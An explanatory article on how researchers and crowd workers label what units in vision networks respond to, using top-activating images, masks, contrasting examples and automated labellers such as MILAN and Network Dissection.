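# How people label what visual features respond to, and how contrasting examples isolate the shared pattern

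## Why it is hard to say what a visual feature responds to

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and computes something from it, most often the name of the object in the picture. It does this using thousands of units, each of which turns the image into a number. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what makes that number rise, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a unit detects. A common way is to look at the images for which the unit produces a high number.

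*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes how the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation. Similarly, a person studying an artificial network looks at the images that excite a unit and labels the unit with a few words for what those images share, such as "chain-link fence".

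### From an image to a number

An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, which many labelling studies use, a unit is a filter, a small block of learned weights that slides across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. This produces a coarse map with one number per position, and the filters in the next layer take such maps as their input. Units in deeper layers can respond to larger areas of the image and pick out more complicated patterns. Averaging a unit's map, or taking its highest value, gives one number for the whole image x, called the unit's activation, f(x).

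Units in the layer just before the model's decision are especially important because simple arithmetic connects them to the answer. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) calls them deep features. ResNet-50, the image classifier in the study, has 2,048. For each class, the model multiplies every deep feature's activation by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the class with the highest total. Inspecting all 2,048 features for each of a thousand classes would be impractical. Wong and colleagues refitted this last step so that each class used only 20 to 30 deep features, few enough for a person to inspect. This lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

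To find out what activates a unit, researchers run a large collection of images (the probing dataset) through the model and rank them by how strongly they activate the unit. The probing dataset is often ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. The highest-ranked images are the unit's top-activating images, and people see only a few of them. Showing nine is common, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Hernandez and colleagues used 15 in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for each unit and showed nine drawn at random from the top 150. Those nine are fewer than one in five thousand of the photographs, and all come from the extreme end of the unit's range.

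Many studies add an activation mask, which highlights the part of each image where the unit responded. Researchers usually make the mask by enlarging the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image and keeping only the regions above a threshold, which Hernandez and colleagues set at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Masks narrow the search. For example, if the highlight always falls on the top half of the image, the ground is an unlikely candidate. But a mask only gives a location, and one location can hold several patterns. A fence in front of a baseball player covers the same pixels as the uniform behind it. Colin and colleagues similarly argue that attribution methods, which mark the pixels that most influenced an output, show where the model responds but often don't show what it responds to.

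### A label is a claim about every image

A label is a hypothesis about how a unit responds to every image, including images nobody has looked at. It is correct only if images with the pattern excite the unit and images without it do not. Naming something that appears in a handful of pictures, as a caption does, is therefore not enough to make a label correct.

Hernandez and colleagues identify a unit with the set of inputs that activate it above a threshold η, E = {x : f(x) > η}, where f(x) is the unit's activation and x ranges over all possible inputs. A good label picks out that set. The set is too large to list, so they use 15 images to represent it, and they concede that such image regions do not completely characterise what the unit does. One of their units, in a network that classifies scenes, responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass without animals nearby. "Grass"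 would therefore be the wrong label, even though it would accurately describe all the images that activate the unit most strongly.

Labels can also improve when tested, as hypotheses do. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used synthetic images, which a computer makes by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit responds strongly. The synthetic image for one unit had eyes and downward-curving edges, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several more images for it, this time making them differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. This suggested that the unit responded to fur texture, and real photographs broadly supported that. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. The spoon is stronger evidence for "fur texture"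 than another dog would have been, because the label "dog's head" gives no reason to expect the unit to respond to a spoon.

### Four patterns in every photograph

Suppose a deep feature carries a large weight for "ballplayer", ImageNet's class for baseball players, and the images that activate it most all show a chain-link fence, a uniform, dirt and a bat. All four are easy to see, but perhaps only one of them raises the activation. The other three would then be co-occurring patterns, which appear alongside the true pattern without activating the feature. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem with a bird on a branch, where the feature might be responding to the bird or to the branch.

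Four candidate labels name a single pattern. Another eleven require two or more patterns together (such as "fence and uniform"), and eleven more accept any one of two or more (such as "fence or uniform"). All 26 labels predict a high activation for every photograph in the set, so a person who writes "baseball uniform" has described the pictures correctly but is guessing what the unit responds to.

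Adding more photographs of ballplayers doesn't help, because each one contains the same four patterns and excludes none of the 26. John Stuart Mill argued more generally in *A System of Logic*, his Victorian treatise on scientific reasoning, that once an observation has been checked for error, more instances that differ only in ways already known not to matter add no evidence. In his view, one instance that lacks a circumstance all the others share is stronger evidence than any number of those repeats.

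The same problem arises with real units. Olah and colleagues set photographs beside synthetic images for several units and asked in the captions whether each unit responds to baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness. They favoured synthetic images for answering such questions because an image built from noise need not include whatever usually surrounds the true pattern. Without constraints, however, the method produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit but means nothing to a person. Strong constraints make the images realistic but, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, risk bringing the misleading correlations back. People also seem to do at least as well with photographs. Colin and colleagues cite one earlier experiment that found natural images more effective than synthetic ones, and another in which synthetic images had little advantage.

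### Agreement and difference

Mill's book describes two remedies. The method of agreement compares cases where the effect occurs and everything except the suspected cause varies. The method of difference starts with a case where the effect occurs and changes only the suspected cause to see whether the effect goes away. For a visual unit, the effect is a high activation and the candidate causes are the patterns in the image.

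In the ballplayer example, the method of agreement uses a photograph with a fence but no baseball, such as one of a bear behind a zoo fence. The method of difference uses the original photograph with the fence painted out. The table shows the result of each test if the fence excites the unit, and how many of the 26 labels would remain possible if that result were the only new evidence.

| Added image | Fence | Uniform | Dirt | Bat | Activation | Labels left of 26 |
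|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ballplayer | yes | yes | yes | yes | high | 26 |
| Bear behind a zoo fence | yes | no | no | no | high | 8 |
| Ballplayer, fence painted out | no | yes | yes | yes | low | 8 |
| Empty sky | no | no | no | no | low | 26 |

The bear image and the edited ballplayer image each leave eight possible labels. The bear leaves "fence" and every label of the form "fence or something else", while the edit leaves "fence" and every label of the form "fence and something else". Only "fence" is in both sets, so using both images rules out the rest. Mill describes both limits in general terms. His method of agreement, which the bear illustrates, cannot exclude the possibility that the effect had different causes in different cases. His method of difference, which the edit illustrates, establishes that the suspected cause is either the cause or an indispensable part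 of it.

Wong and colleagues applied the method of agreement by showing annotators strongly activating images from two classes at once. Edited pairs apply the method of difference directly. Near-miss images, which are existing photographs that resemble a strongly activating image but barely activate the unit, only approximate it, because two real photographs nearly always differ in more than one respect. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) builds on a related idea. It identifies co-occurring features as the main problem with top-activating images and supplies contrasting examples to correct for it. The empty sky in the bottom row is too loose a contrast to be useful, because it has none of the four patterns and its low activation is therefore expected under all 26 labels.

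The arithmetic makes both methods look better than they are, because it treats the list of four as complete. If the unit responds to a diagonal mesh, fishing nets and wire baskets will excite it too, but eliminating options among fence, uniform, dirt and bat won't show this unless someone thinks of the mesh first. Activations are also graded, so experimenters have to decide how large a drop counts as "low".

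The fence example comes from a real case. Annotators in the study by Wong and colleagues identified "chainlink fence" as a pattern behind the model's "ballplayer" answers and judged that it belonged to the surroundings, not the player. The researchers then edited fences into photographs of other things, and the model with the refitted last step changed its answer to "ballplayer". This is good evidence that the fence affects the model's answers, but it is slightly indirect evidence about the unit, because the test measured the final answer and a fence could influence that answer through several deep features.

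### Units with more than one trigger

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns rather than the single pattern our example has assumed so far. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Polysemantic units are the visual counterpart of what Mill called plurality of causes, which he considered the characteristic weakness of the method of agreement. If a unit responded to bears and, separately, to baseball bats, it would be highly active for both the zoo photograph and the ballplayer. The two images would share only a fence, so a careful annotator would wrongly label the unit "fence". Mill recommended collecting many varied instances and including cases where the effect is absent.

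A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition: a model may represent more patterns than it has units, so that each unit represents several. If so, it may help to look at combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such combinations. Its encoder takes the list of activations e from one layer, or from one patch of the image, and computes a longer list z = σ(W(e − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and σ is a simple function that, in the most common designs, sets negative values to zero. A decoder then reconstructs e from z. Training penalises reconstruction errors and keeps most entries of z at or near zero, with the aim that each entry represents one pattern. The entries of z are units too, and people label them in the same way.

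It is still unclear whether the hope is justified. In experiments with 481 people, Colin and colleagues found that directions learned by a related technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, had more recognisable shared patterns than single neurons did. But in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on SAEs as inconclusive, and found that the standard measures of their interpretability did not correlate with one another. In any case, an SAE addresses only the mixing of patterns within a unit. If a unit responds only to fences but its top-activating images all show ballplayers, the annotator is still left with 26 possible labels.

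### What people use the labels for

One use of labels is to find features that a model should not rely on. A classifier that recognises ballplayers partly by the fence will make mistakes when a fence appears somewhere else. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs may not reveal this, because fences and ballplayers appear together there too. Hernandez and colleagues used automatically generated labels to search for face-sensitive units in models trained on photographs with blurred faces. They also used labels to find and delete units that responded to text in images, which made a classifier more robust because the text had been spuriously associated with the classes.

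Labels also help to explain individual errors. For more than 30 per cent of the mistakes made by the refitted model of Wong and colleagues, setting a single deep feature to zero corrected the answer. When people saw a misclassified image next to a synthetic picture of the strongest feature for the wrong class, they judged the pattern to be present about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a randomly chosen feature. Knowing the pattern suggests which training photographs to add, so a wrong label would lead someone to collect the wrong ones. For an error that involved maracas and a feature for "red tips", Wong and colleagues proposed adding photographs of maracas without red tips.

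The third use has become more common as models have grown. No team of annotators can label every unit in a large network, so researchers build systems that write labels automatically, and judge these systems by how well their labels agree with people's. Hernandez and colleagues collected labels for about 20,000 units in seven models, with three people labelling each unit, then trained a labelling system on some of the labels and scored it on the rest. Such a test treats human errors as correct answers. If annotators called the fence unit "baseball uniform", a system that gives the same answer scores well, and one that correctly answers "fence" scores poorly. Hernandez and colleagues describe the comparison as a sanity check on their system, not as direct evidence that its labels are reliable.

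## Naming a unit from its strongest images alone

To label a unit in the simplest way, a researcher picks the images that activate it most, highlights the regions where it responded, and asks a person whether those regions show the same thing and, if so, what to call it. Images that don't activate the unit play little or no part. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers built several collections of human labels this way. Since then, vision-language models, which take in images and text together, have taken over much of the naming, but the task is much the same.

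### Sixty images and a free choice of words

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, ran an early version of this method on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They wanted to know what a network learns when it is trained to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They compared two networks with the design of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. One had learned to name 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million photographs, without labels for objects such as beds or lamps. The other had learned ImageNet's object classes.

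To find the responding region, Zhou and colleagues covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a top-activating image, ran the image through the network again and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated this across a dense grid, about 5,000 times per image. A large change meant the unit depended on what the patch hid. They lined up the resulting maps of these changes from many images on the point of strongest response and averaged them. In the deepest convolutional stage of the scene network, a unit can in principle receive information from a square 195 pixels wide. The measured region was about 72 pixels wide on average, roughly a seventh of that area, which ruled out much of the photograph as a source of wrong names.

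Workers saw 60 images for each unit, segmented to show the region where the unit responded. They typed a name for the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the name in one of six categories, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues gave them no list of terms, because a list could have biased the answers or hidden interesting properties. They also planted three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker could submit the task only after marking all three as misfits.

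A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the name the worker had given it. In each layer, around 60 per cent of the units had a precision above 75 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues counted only those units when they compared categories. In the deepest convolutional stage of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. The scene network had more object detectors than the network trained on objects.

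Precision measures only how consistent a set of images is. If all 60 images for a unit show ballplayers behind a fence and the highlighted regions include both, "fence" and "uniform" each score 100 per cent. The planted images catch careless workers, but they don't help to choose between the two labels because, like the empty sky in the ballplayer example, they probably contain neither a fence nor a uniform.

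Zhou and colleagues tested some object names on more than the top images. They used the named units to outline objects in a separate, fully annotated collection of scenes, and many of the units did this well. This is stronger evidence for a name like "lamp" than the workers' agreement with their own labels.

### One object class at a time

Several earlier papers had reported, mostly from casual inspection of a few images, that filters in convolutional neural networks respond to parts of objects. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, set out to count how many filters do. They took the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, after further training the network on object detection, and paired each filter with each of 16 object classes, which gave 4,096 pairs to examine.

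For each question, an annotator saw the ten images of one class that activated the filter most. Shading dimmed each image except where the filter was active, and a green square marked the peak. The annotator decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten images, then chose one of five answers:

- yes, a part of the object
- yes, background
- yes, something else
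- no
- not sure

After answering "yes", the annotator typed a name. Two experts did all the labelling, each taking half the classes, and they agreed on 79 per cent of the questions both answered.

For an average class, the annotators found no shared concept for 78 per cent of the 256 filters. Another 7 per cent (18 filters) matched a part of the object, and 3 per cent matched background such as grass, road or sky. The remaining 10 per cent matched something else, most often a colour or texture, but sometimes a piece of a part or several parts together. If the annotators had not been able to answer "no", they would have named the filters without a shared concept too, and readers could not have told from the labels which filters those were.

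The low figure is for filters in general, however, not the few that most affect the model's answer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off each filter in turn and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Only about nine filters per class made a clear difference. Of those, 40 per cent matched a part and only 18 per cent had no recognisable concept. Someone explaining a model's decisions is therefore more likely to find a name for a filter than someone picking filters at random.

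### Why people found more parts than a detection test

The photographs came from PASCAL-Part, a dataset that already contained outlines of object parts, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues could also test the filters without annotators. After some tidying, the dataset had 105 kinds of part, such as "cat ear" and "bicycle wheel". By human judgement, 59 of these "emerged", meaning that the experts matched them to a filter, but only 34 emerged by detection accuracy.

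The detection test covered every example of the class in the dataset. Each peak in a filter's activation map, however weak, counted as a detection. A detection was correct if the overlap between its box and the true box around the part was at least 0.4 of the total area the two boxes covered. The researchers ranked the detections by activation and calculated their average precision, which is high only if the filter finds most examples of the part and seldom fires elsewhere. They counted a part as having emerged if the best combination of filters scored above 30 per cent. The test was generous because they trained a correction that moved and resized the boxes, searched for the best combination of filters, and showed the network only the area around the right object.

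Even so, a filter can easily pass the human test and fail this one. Suppose a filter responds most strongly to car wheels but also responds, more weakly, to headlights and door handles. All ten of the strongest images show wheels, and the annotator correctly says so. But across the whole dataset, the weaker responses count as false alarms and lower the score. The results fit this explanation. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ignored false alarms and asked only whether a combination of filters found more than half of a part's examples, 71 of the 105 parts passed. The filters responded to most parts, but also to other things.

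The annotators' choice of words also affected the comparison. Ten of the 34 parts that passed the detection test did not emerge by human judgement. Four of these were animal torsos, which the annotators preferred to call "back" or "belly", and another four were views of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus. The annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part did not include, including bicycle spokes and car grilles.

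The figure of 59 reflects what the filters respond to most strongly, while 34 is closer to what they detect in general. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how well a filter labeled "wheel" would work as a wheel detector.

### The filter for wheels, legs and paws

The annotators gave one filter three names: "wheel" when they saw its strongest car images, "leg" for its cow images and "paw" for its cat images. If they had seen only the strongest images across all classes, those might all have come from one class, and the annotators might have labeled the filter a wheel detector.

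Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that the filter responds to several kinds of stimulus, and suggested that a higher-order pattern people do not notice may connect them. The three names are consistent with either a polysemantic filter or one that responds to a single pattern shared by wheels, legs and paws, perhaps something about the lowest part of an object where it meets the ground. Each annotator was asked about one class, so nobody had to look for such a pattern.

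Other names carried over between classes. Some filters responded to wheels on both cars and bicycles, and a filter that responded to grass in one outdoor class usually did so in the others. Labelling class by class reveals which names carry over and which don't, but it also makes co-occurring patterns harder to separate within each question. Ten photographs of cars have even more in common than ten photographs of mixed subjects, and an annotator who sees only cars cannot easily tell a response to wheels from a response to the dark strip of shadow beneath them.

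### Three sentences for each of 20,000 units

Hernandez and colleagues collected labels for about 20,000 units for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, in a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS. Its seven models cover more kinds than the earlier studies did. AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-152 are classifiers, BigGAN generates images, and DINO learns from images without class labels. AlexNet, ResNet-152 and BigGAN each appear in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on the scene photographs of Places365.

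Three Mechanical Turk workers described each unit's 15 masked images. Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 per cent, and had to pass a short test. In the test, they chose the best description for each of two hand-picked units from VGG-16, a classifier outside the dataset. Workers had up to an hour per unit but needed about 30 seconds, for which they earned $0.08, or $9.60 an hour. At that rate, the roughly 60,000 descriptions cost about $4,900 in pay.

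The instruction read, "In one sentence, summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." Hernandez and colleagues also told workers that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things, and asked them not to mention that they were describing highlighted regions. Elsewhere, they describe the task as asking what the regions have in common, which is a different question. Workers asked to summarize everything are likely to list what they see. This helps with a polysemantic unit, because a worker can write "dog faces and cupcakes" without inventing a link between them. It works less well for the fence unit, because a conscientious worker would also mention the uniform.

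The wording left room for very different answers. For one ResNet-152 unit, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could be fair summaries of the same 15 images, but they imply different responses to new images. A photograph of a drinking straw should excite the unit if it detects long, thin objects, but not if it detects brown snakes. The workers couldn't test this because the task contained no further images. The figures on agreement measure how often annotators differ like this.

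### Training a labeller on the answers

The automatic labeller that Hernandez and colleagues trained on these descriptions is called MILAN. It combines two models. The first, an image-captioning network, estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for the set of masked images E. The second is a language model that has seen only the text of the descriptions. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions with the captioning network and picks the one with the highest value of

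log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

Subtracting the second term favours descriptions specific to the images. Suppose the captioning network gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "splashes of water" 0.08, while people write "animals" for 5 per cent of all units and "splashes of water" for 0.05 per cent. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" scores −1.01, so the more specific description ranks higher even though the captioning network gave it a lower probability. The weight λ is small because subtracting the full term penalises ordinary words such as "the" and produces clumsy sentences.

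Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four classifiers, leaving each out of the training data in turn, and compared its descriptions with people's using BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38. The captioning network alone scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so the subtraction helped in every case, though once by only 0.01. But the subtraction doesn't separate patterns that occur together. "Baseball uniform" is a specific description, so it would keep its advantage over a vaguer one even if the unit didn't respond to uniforms.

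MILAN also mislabelled some units. It called one "athletes" when the highlighted region showed the crowd, and another "noodle dishes" when that unit responded to yellow and green animals, food and instruments.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, later scored several automatic labellers against the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS and found that labelling every unit "depictions" scored higher than all of them. They attributed this to noise and disagreement among the annotators, which they thought favoured generic wording, and concluded that the dataset was unreliable for comparing methods. The result also casts doubt on the scoring, since a text-similarity measure that rewards such a generic label is a poor way to evaluate labels.

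### Free text or a fixed list

The main alternative to free text is to choose the label from a list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled Broden, a dataset in which most images carry labels for individual pixels, covering colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they kept the positions where its activation fell in the top 0.5 per cent and compared the resulting masks with the labelled pixels for each concept. The score is the intersection over union:

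IoU = (pixels in both the unit's mask and the concept) / (pixels in either one),

with both counts taken over the whole dataset. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

This method has a great advantage over a worker with 15 images because it also counts images that the worker would never have seen. If a unit responds to fences, every uniform without a fence adds to the denominator of the fraction for "uniform" but not to the numerator, which lowers the wrong label's score. However, the method can find the right label only if it is on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks.

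Network Dissection compared its labels with free-text names that Mechanical Turk workers had written for units in the scene network of Zhou and colleagues. New raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches for each unit and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among units whose human names had already passed such a check, a second group of raters accepted 91 per cent of the human names in the last convolutional layer and 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels. In the first layer, they accepted 82 per cent of the human names but only 37 per cent of the labels, because the Broden dataset had too few colours and textures to match what those units respond to.

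Some of the differences are real disagreements about what a unit responds to. Network Dissection labeled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Testing the unit on images of window blinds would distinguish between the two labels, but a yes-or-no question about the top images cannot.

Free-text labels are not always better than labels picked from a list, however. Bai and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate four automatic labels for each unit, from 1 to 5, next to its ten top-activating images. On units from ResNet-50, MILAN's free-text descriptions averaged 3.21, barely above Network Dissection's 3.14. CLIP-Dissect, which also picks from a list but matches words to images with a vision-language model instead of labelled pixels, averaged 3.67. Bai and colleagues' own method, Describe-and-Dissect, scored highest, at 4.15. It uses one model to caption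 the top images, another to summarise the captions into candidate labels, and a third to generate pictures of each candidate to test which ones activate the unit. The ratings still measure how well a label describes ten strong images, which the top-image protocol already rewards.

Putting a pattern into words can also lose information. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra either the top-activating images of an SAE unit or a sentence it had written about them, then asked which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. With one vision model and photographs of North American birds, it chose correctly 66.3 per cent of the time from the images and 62.8 per cent from the sentence, where chance was 50. On ImageNet the gap was only 0.6 points. This may be because it is easier to distinguish a dog from a bus in everyday words than to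 describe small differences in plumage.

### Masks or whole images

Studies also differ in how much of each image they show people. Zhou and colleagues segmented the images, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues dimmed the surroundings but left them visible, and other researchers showed whole photographs. Hiding the surroundings narrows down what the unit could be responding to, but it can also remove something the unit depends on, such as the animals near the grass in the example from Hernandez and colleagues. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that an earlier automatic method missed patterns that belong to the whole image because it relied on crops. Their own method uses both crops and whole images.

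The form of the highlight also makes a difference. In a smaller test with 200 units and 1,000 pairs of bird photographs, Gu and colleagues compared a coloured overlay, redder where activation was higher, with a plain outline around the active patches. GPT-5.6-Terra picked the right photograph 70.6 per cent of the time with the overlay and 67.0 per cent with the outline. The researchers suggest that the overlay separates strong from weak regions more clearly, which would matter most when much of the image is active. Because a model did the judging, this is only indirect evidence about people.

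Even a clearer highlight shows only where in an image a unit responds. Gu and colleagues show two SAE units with nearly identical top images and highlighted regions. When they changed each unit's activation and turned the result back into an image, one unit controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was. An annotator who followed the four steps perfectly would probably give both units the same name.

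### The same task with a model as annotator

The 2026 paper *Letting the neural code speak*, which applies automatic labelling to neurons in monkeys' visual systems, outlines how the field moved from human annotators to vision-language models. It lists the work of Hernandez and colleagues as one of the steps.

Some recent prompts closely resemble the old protocol. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a vision-language model nine top-activating images in a three-by-three grid and asks for a single sentence describing what the unit responds to. A sample answer is "white and brown dogs". The images are whole and unmasked, but the prompt also lists each one's activation strength on a scale from 0 to 10, which the Mechanical Turk tasks did not. These scores could help a careful reader notice, for example, that the brown dogs score higher than the white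 ones.

Some studies still rely on human judgement. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the researchers looked through the top-activating images of SAE units themselves and judged whether the same concepts kept appearing, which is the most informal version of the basic protocol. Other studies use crowd workers to grade automatic labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) warns that Mechanical Turk workers often make errors and may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, so some fields may need expert raters.

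Newer labelling methods also try to correct names that looked right on the first images. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ImageNet class names, including the five whose photographs activate the unit most. A language model uses the scores so far to propose another name, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The new name's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general name, LINE keeps the name with the highest score. On average, about 25 per cent of the concepts LINE found were outside the predefined vocabulary.

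One unit was first named "pool table", but LINE changed the name to "weightlifting" after the new pictures produced higher activations. The new name is better tested than one based on the top images alone. But a generated picture of weightlifting is likely to show a barbell, a person and a gym, and a high activation doesn't show which of these the unit responds to.

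## Showing images from two classes that share a feature

Wong and colleagues applied the method of agreement to deep features that a classifier used to recognise two different classes. For each feature, they showed annotators the images from each class that activated it most, so the annotators could rule out anything found in only one class, such as a baseball uniform.

The researchers wanted to find out which patterns a model had learned to associate with each class. Their companion blog post, *Debuggable Deep Networks*, points out that this is easier with text, where someone can add or remove a word and see whether the model's answer changes. They had no automatic tool for breaking photographs into pieces comparable to words, so they asked Mechanical Turk workers to name the patterns.

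### From 2,048 features to a few dozen

The design only works if researchers can tell which classes use a feature. In a standard ResNet-50, each of the 1,000 classes gives some weight to each of the 2,048 deep features, about two million weights in total. Wong and colleagues wanted a sparse decision layer, a final layer in which most weights are exactly zero.

To get one, they used a statistical method called the elastic net. In its simplest form, for predicting a single number y, it finds the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

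(1/2N) ‖Xᵀβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ (1 − α) · ½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ].

Here X holds the activations of the deep features for N images, rescaled so that each feature has mean zero and variance one. The first term measures the prediction error. The bracketed term is a penalty on the weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty combines ‖β‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖β‖₂², the sum of their squares, in proportions set by α.

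Cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the sum of sizes by 0.01, as much as cutting it from 1.02 to 1.01. The same cuts lower the sum of squares by 0.0003 and about 0.02. Penalizing the sum of sizes therefore keeps pushing small weights down until they reach zero, unless the feature reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. Penalizing the sum of squares tends to bring in features together when they carry nearly the same information, so a sparse layer can still contain several features for fences. For classification, Wong and colleagues used a version of the method that predicts class probabilities.

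They started with a λ so high that every weight was zero, then lowered it step by step to produce a series of layers from empty to dense. They chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5 per cent of the best. Fitting the whole series on ImageNet's million-odd training images took about six hours.

A short list of features is useful only if the model depends on it. Wong and colleagues checked this by restricting each layer to its ten most heavily weighted features per class. The standard layer's accuracy fell from 74.0 to 58.5 per cent, while the sparse layer's fell only from 72.2 to 69.8. When they instead removed those ten features and kept the rest, the standard layer still reached 55.2 per cent, but the sparse layer dropped to 10.8. Someone who labels ten features per class has therefore covered most of what the sparse model uses, but missed much of what the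 standard model uses.

### Six photographs and two class names

Wong and colleagues ran the labelling task on the same ResNet-50 twice, once with its standard decision layer and once with the sparse one. For each version, they randomly drew 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a deep feature. A feature counted as shared only if its weight for both classes was more than 5 per cent of the maximum weight. For each class, they chose the three photographs that activated the feature most.

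Annotators saw the six photographs whole, grouped under the two class names. One task paired "marimba/xylophone" with "ice lolly/lolly". The annotator answered five questions:

- whether the six images had a prominent common pattern
- how confident they were, from 0 to 3
- what the pattern was, in a short sentence or a few keywords
- whether it was part of the marimba or of its surroundings
- whether it was part of the ice lolly or of its surroundings

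The instructions explained the last two questions by giving a wheel as an example of part of a car and a road as an example of its surroundings. Asking about each class separately matters because the same pattern can be part of one object but only be near another. In one pair, annotators judged the shared pattern to be part of a greenhouse but in the surroundings of a bullet train.

Five annotators did each task and were each paid $0.07 per task, so the 2,000 tasks cost about $700. Wong and colleagues discarded blank answers and removed annotators who left more than 80 per cent of their tasks blank. They kept a task only if at least three of its five annotators had made a selection.

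A majority vote, weighted by confidence, decided the result. If two annotators see a pattern with confidence 3 and three see none with confidence 1, the vote is six to three for a pattern, although most annotators saw none. This weighting is sensible if confident people are more often right, which Wong and colleagues did not test.

The vote applied to the multiple-choice answers. For the written descriptions, the researchers showed the annotators' words in a word cloud and had no rule for combining them into a single label. A task could therefore count as a success even if the annotators who answered "yes" had different patterns in mind.

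### What the annotators found

Annotators identified a pattern in about 47 per cent of cases with the sparse layer and about 28 per cent with the standard layer, where each case is a link between a feature and one class. Wong and colleagues describe the difference as 20 per cent more cases, by which they mean percentage points.

Annotators placed the pattern in the surroundings in about 12 per cent of all cases for the sparse layer and just under 10 per cent for the standard layer. The sparse layer therefore exposed slightly more spurious links, but they made up a smaller share of the patterns annotators found, about a quarter compared with a third for the standard layer.

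Even with the sparse layer, more than half the cases produced no agreed pattern. Some features may respond to something too subtle to call "prominent", and others may respond to different things in the two classes. A feature may also have been barely active in one of the classes, because the selection rule set a minimum for its weight but not for its activation. Even the three photographs that activated it most in that class may have done so only weakly.

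This last possibility also complicates the comparison between the layers. A standard layer gives every feature some weight for every class, including features that seldom respond to that class. In a sparse layer, a feature keeps weight only if it reduces the error. Some of the 19-point gap may therefore come from standard-layer tasks in which three of the six photographs hardly activated the feature. Reporting the activations next to the answers would have settled this.

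Annotators most often named patterns involving colour and shape. This is plausible for pairs like a marimba and an ice lolly, which have little else in common. But the instructions gave "red color" as a sample answer, which may have encouraged people to look for colours.

Answer quality is another concern. Kay (2025) gave Mechanical Turk workers 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read the questions and agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other. Most pairs were negatively correlated on two other recruitment sites, but more than 96 per cent were positively correlated on Mechanical Turk. Neither common attention checks nor recruiting only workers with high reputations fixed the problem.

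Kay collected these answers later and for a different kind of task, so they don't give an error rate for the pattern study. But they suggest that removing blank answers does little to filter out careless work, since a careless worker can click "yes" every time. Careless answers should affect both layers about equally and would probably narrow the gap between them, so the finding that the layers differ is more reliable than the separate figures of 47 and 28 per cent.

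### Two missing comparisons

If people saw three random photographs of marimbas and three of ice lollies, some would still report a common pattern. Wong and colleagues did not include such a control, so nobody knows how often their annotators would have found a pattern in photographs that shared no feature.

Photographs chosen for a shared feature should have at least as much in common as photographs chosen at random, so the false-alarm rate is probably no higher than the standard layer's 28 per cent. If that rate is about the same for both layers, chance resemblance can't easily explain the remaining 19 points of the sparse layer's 47 per cent. But it could explain most of what annotators found in the standard layer.

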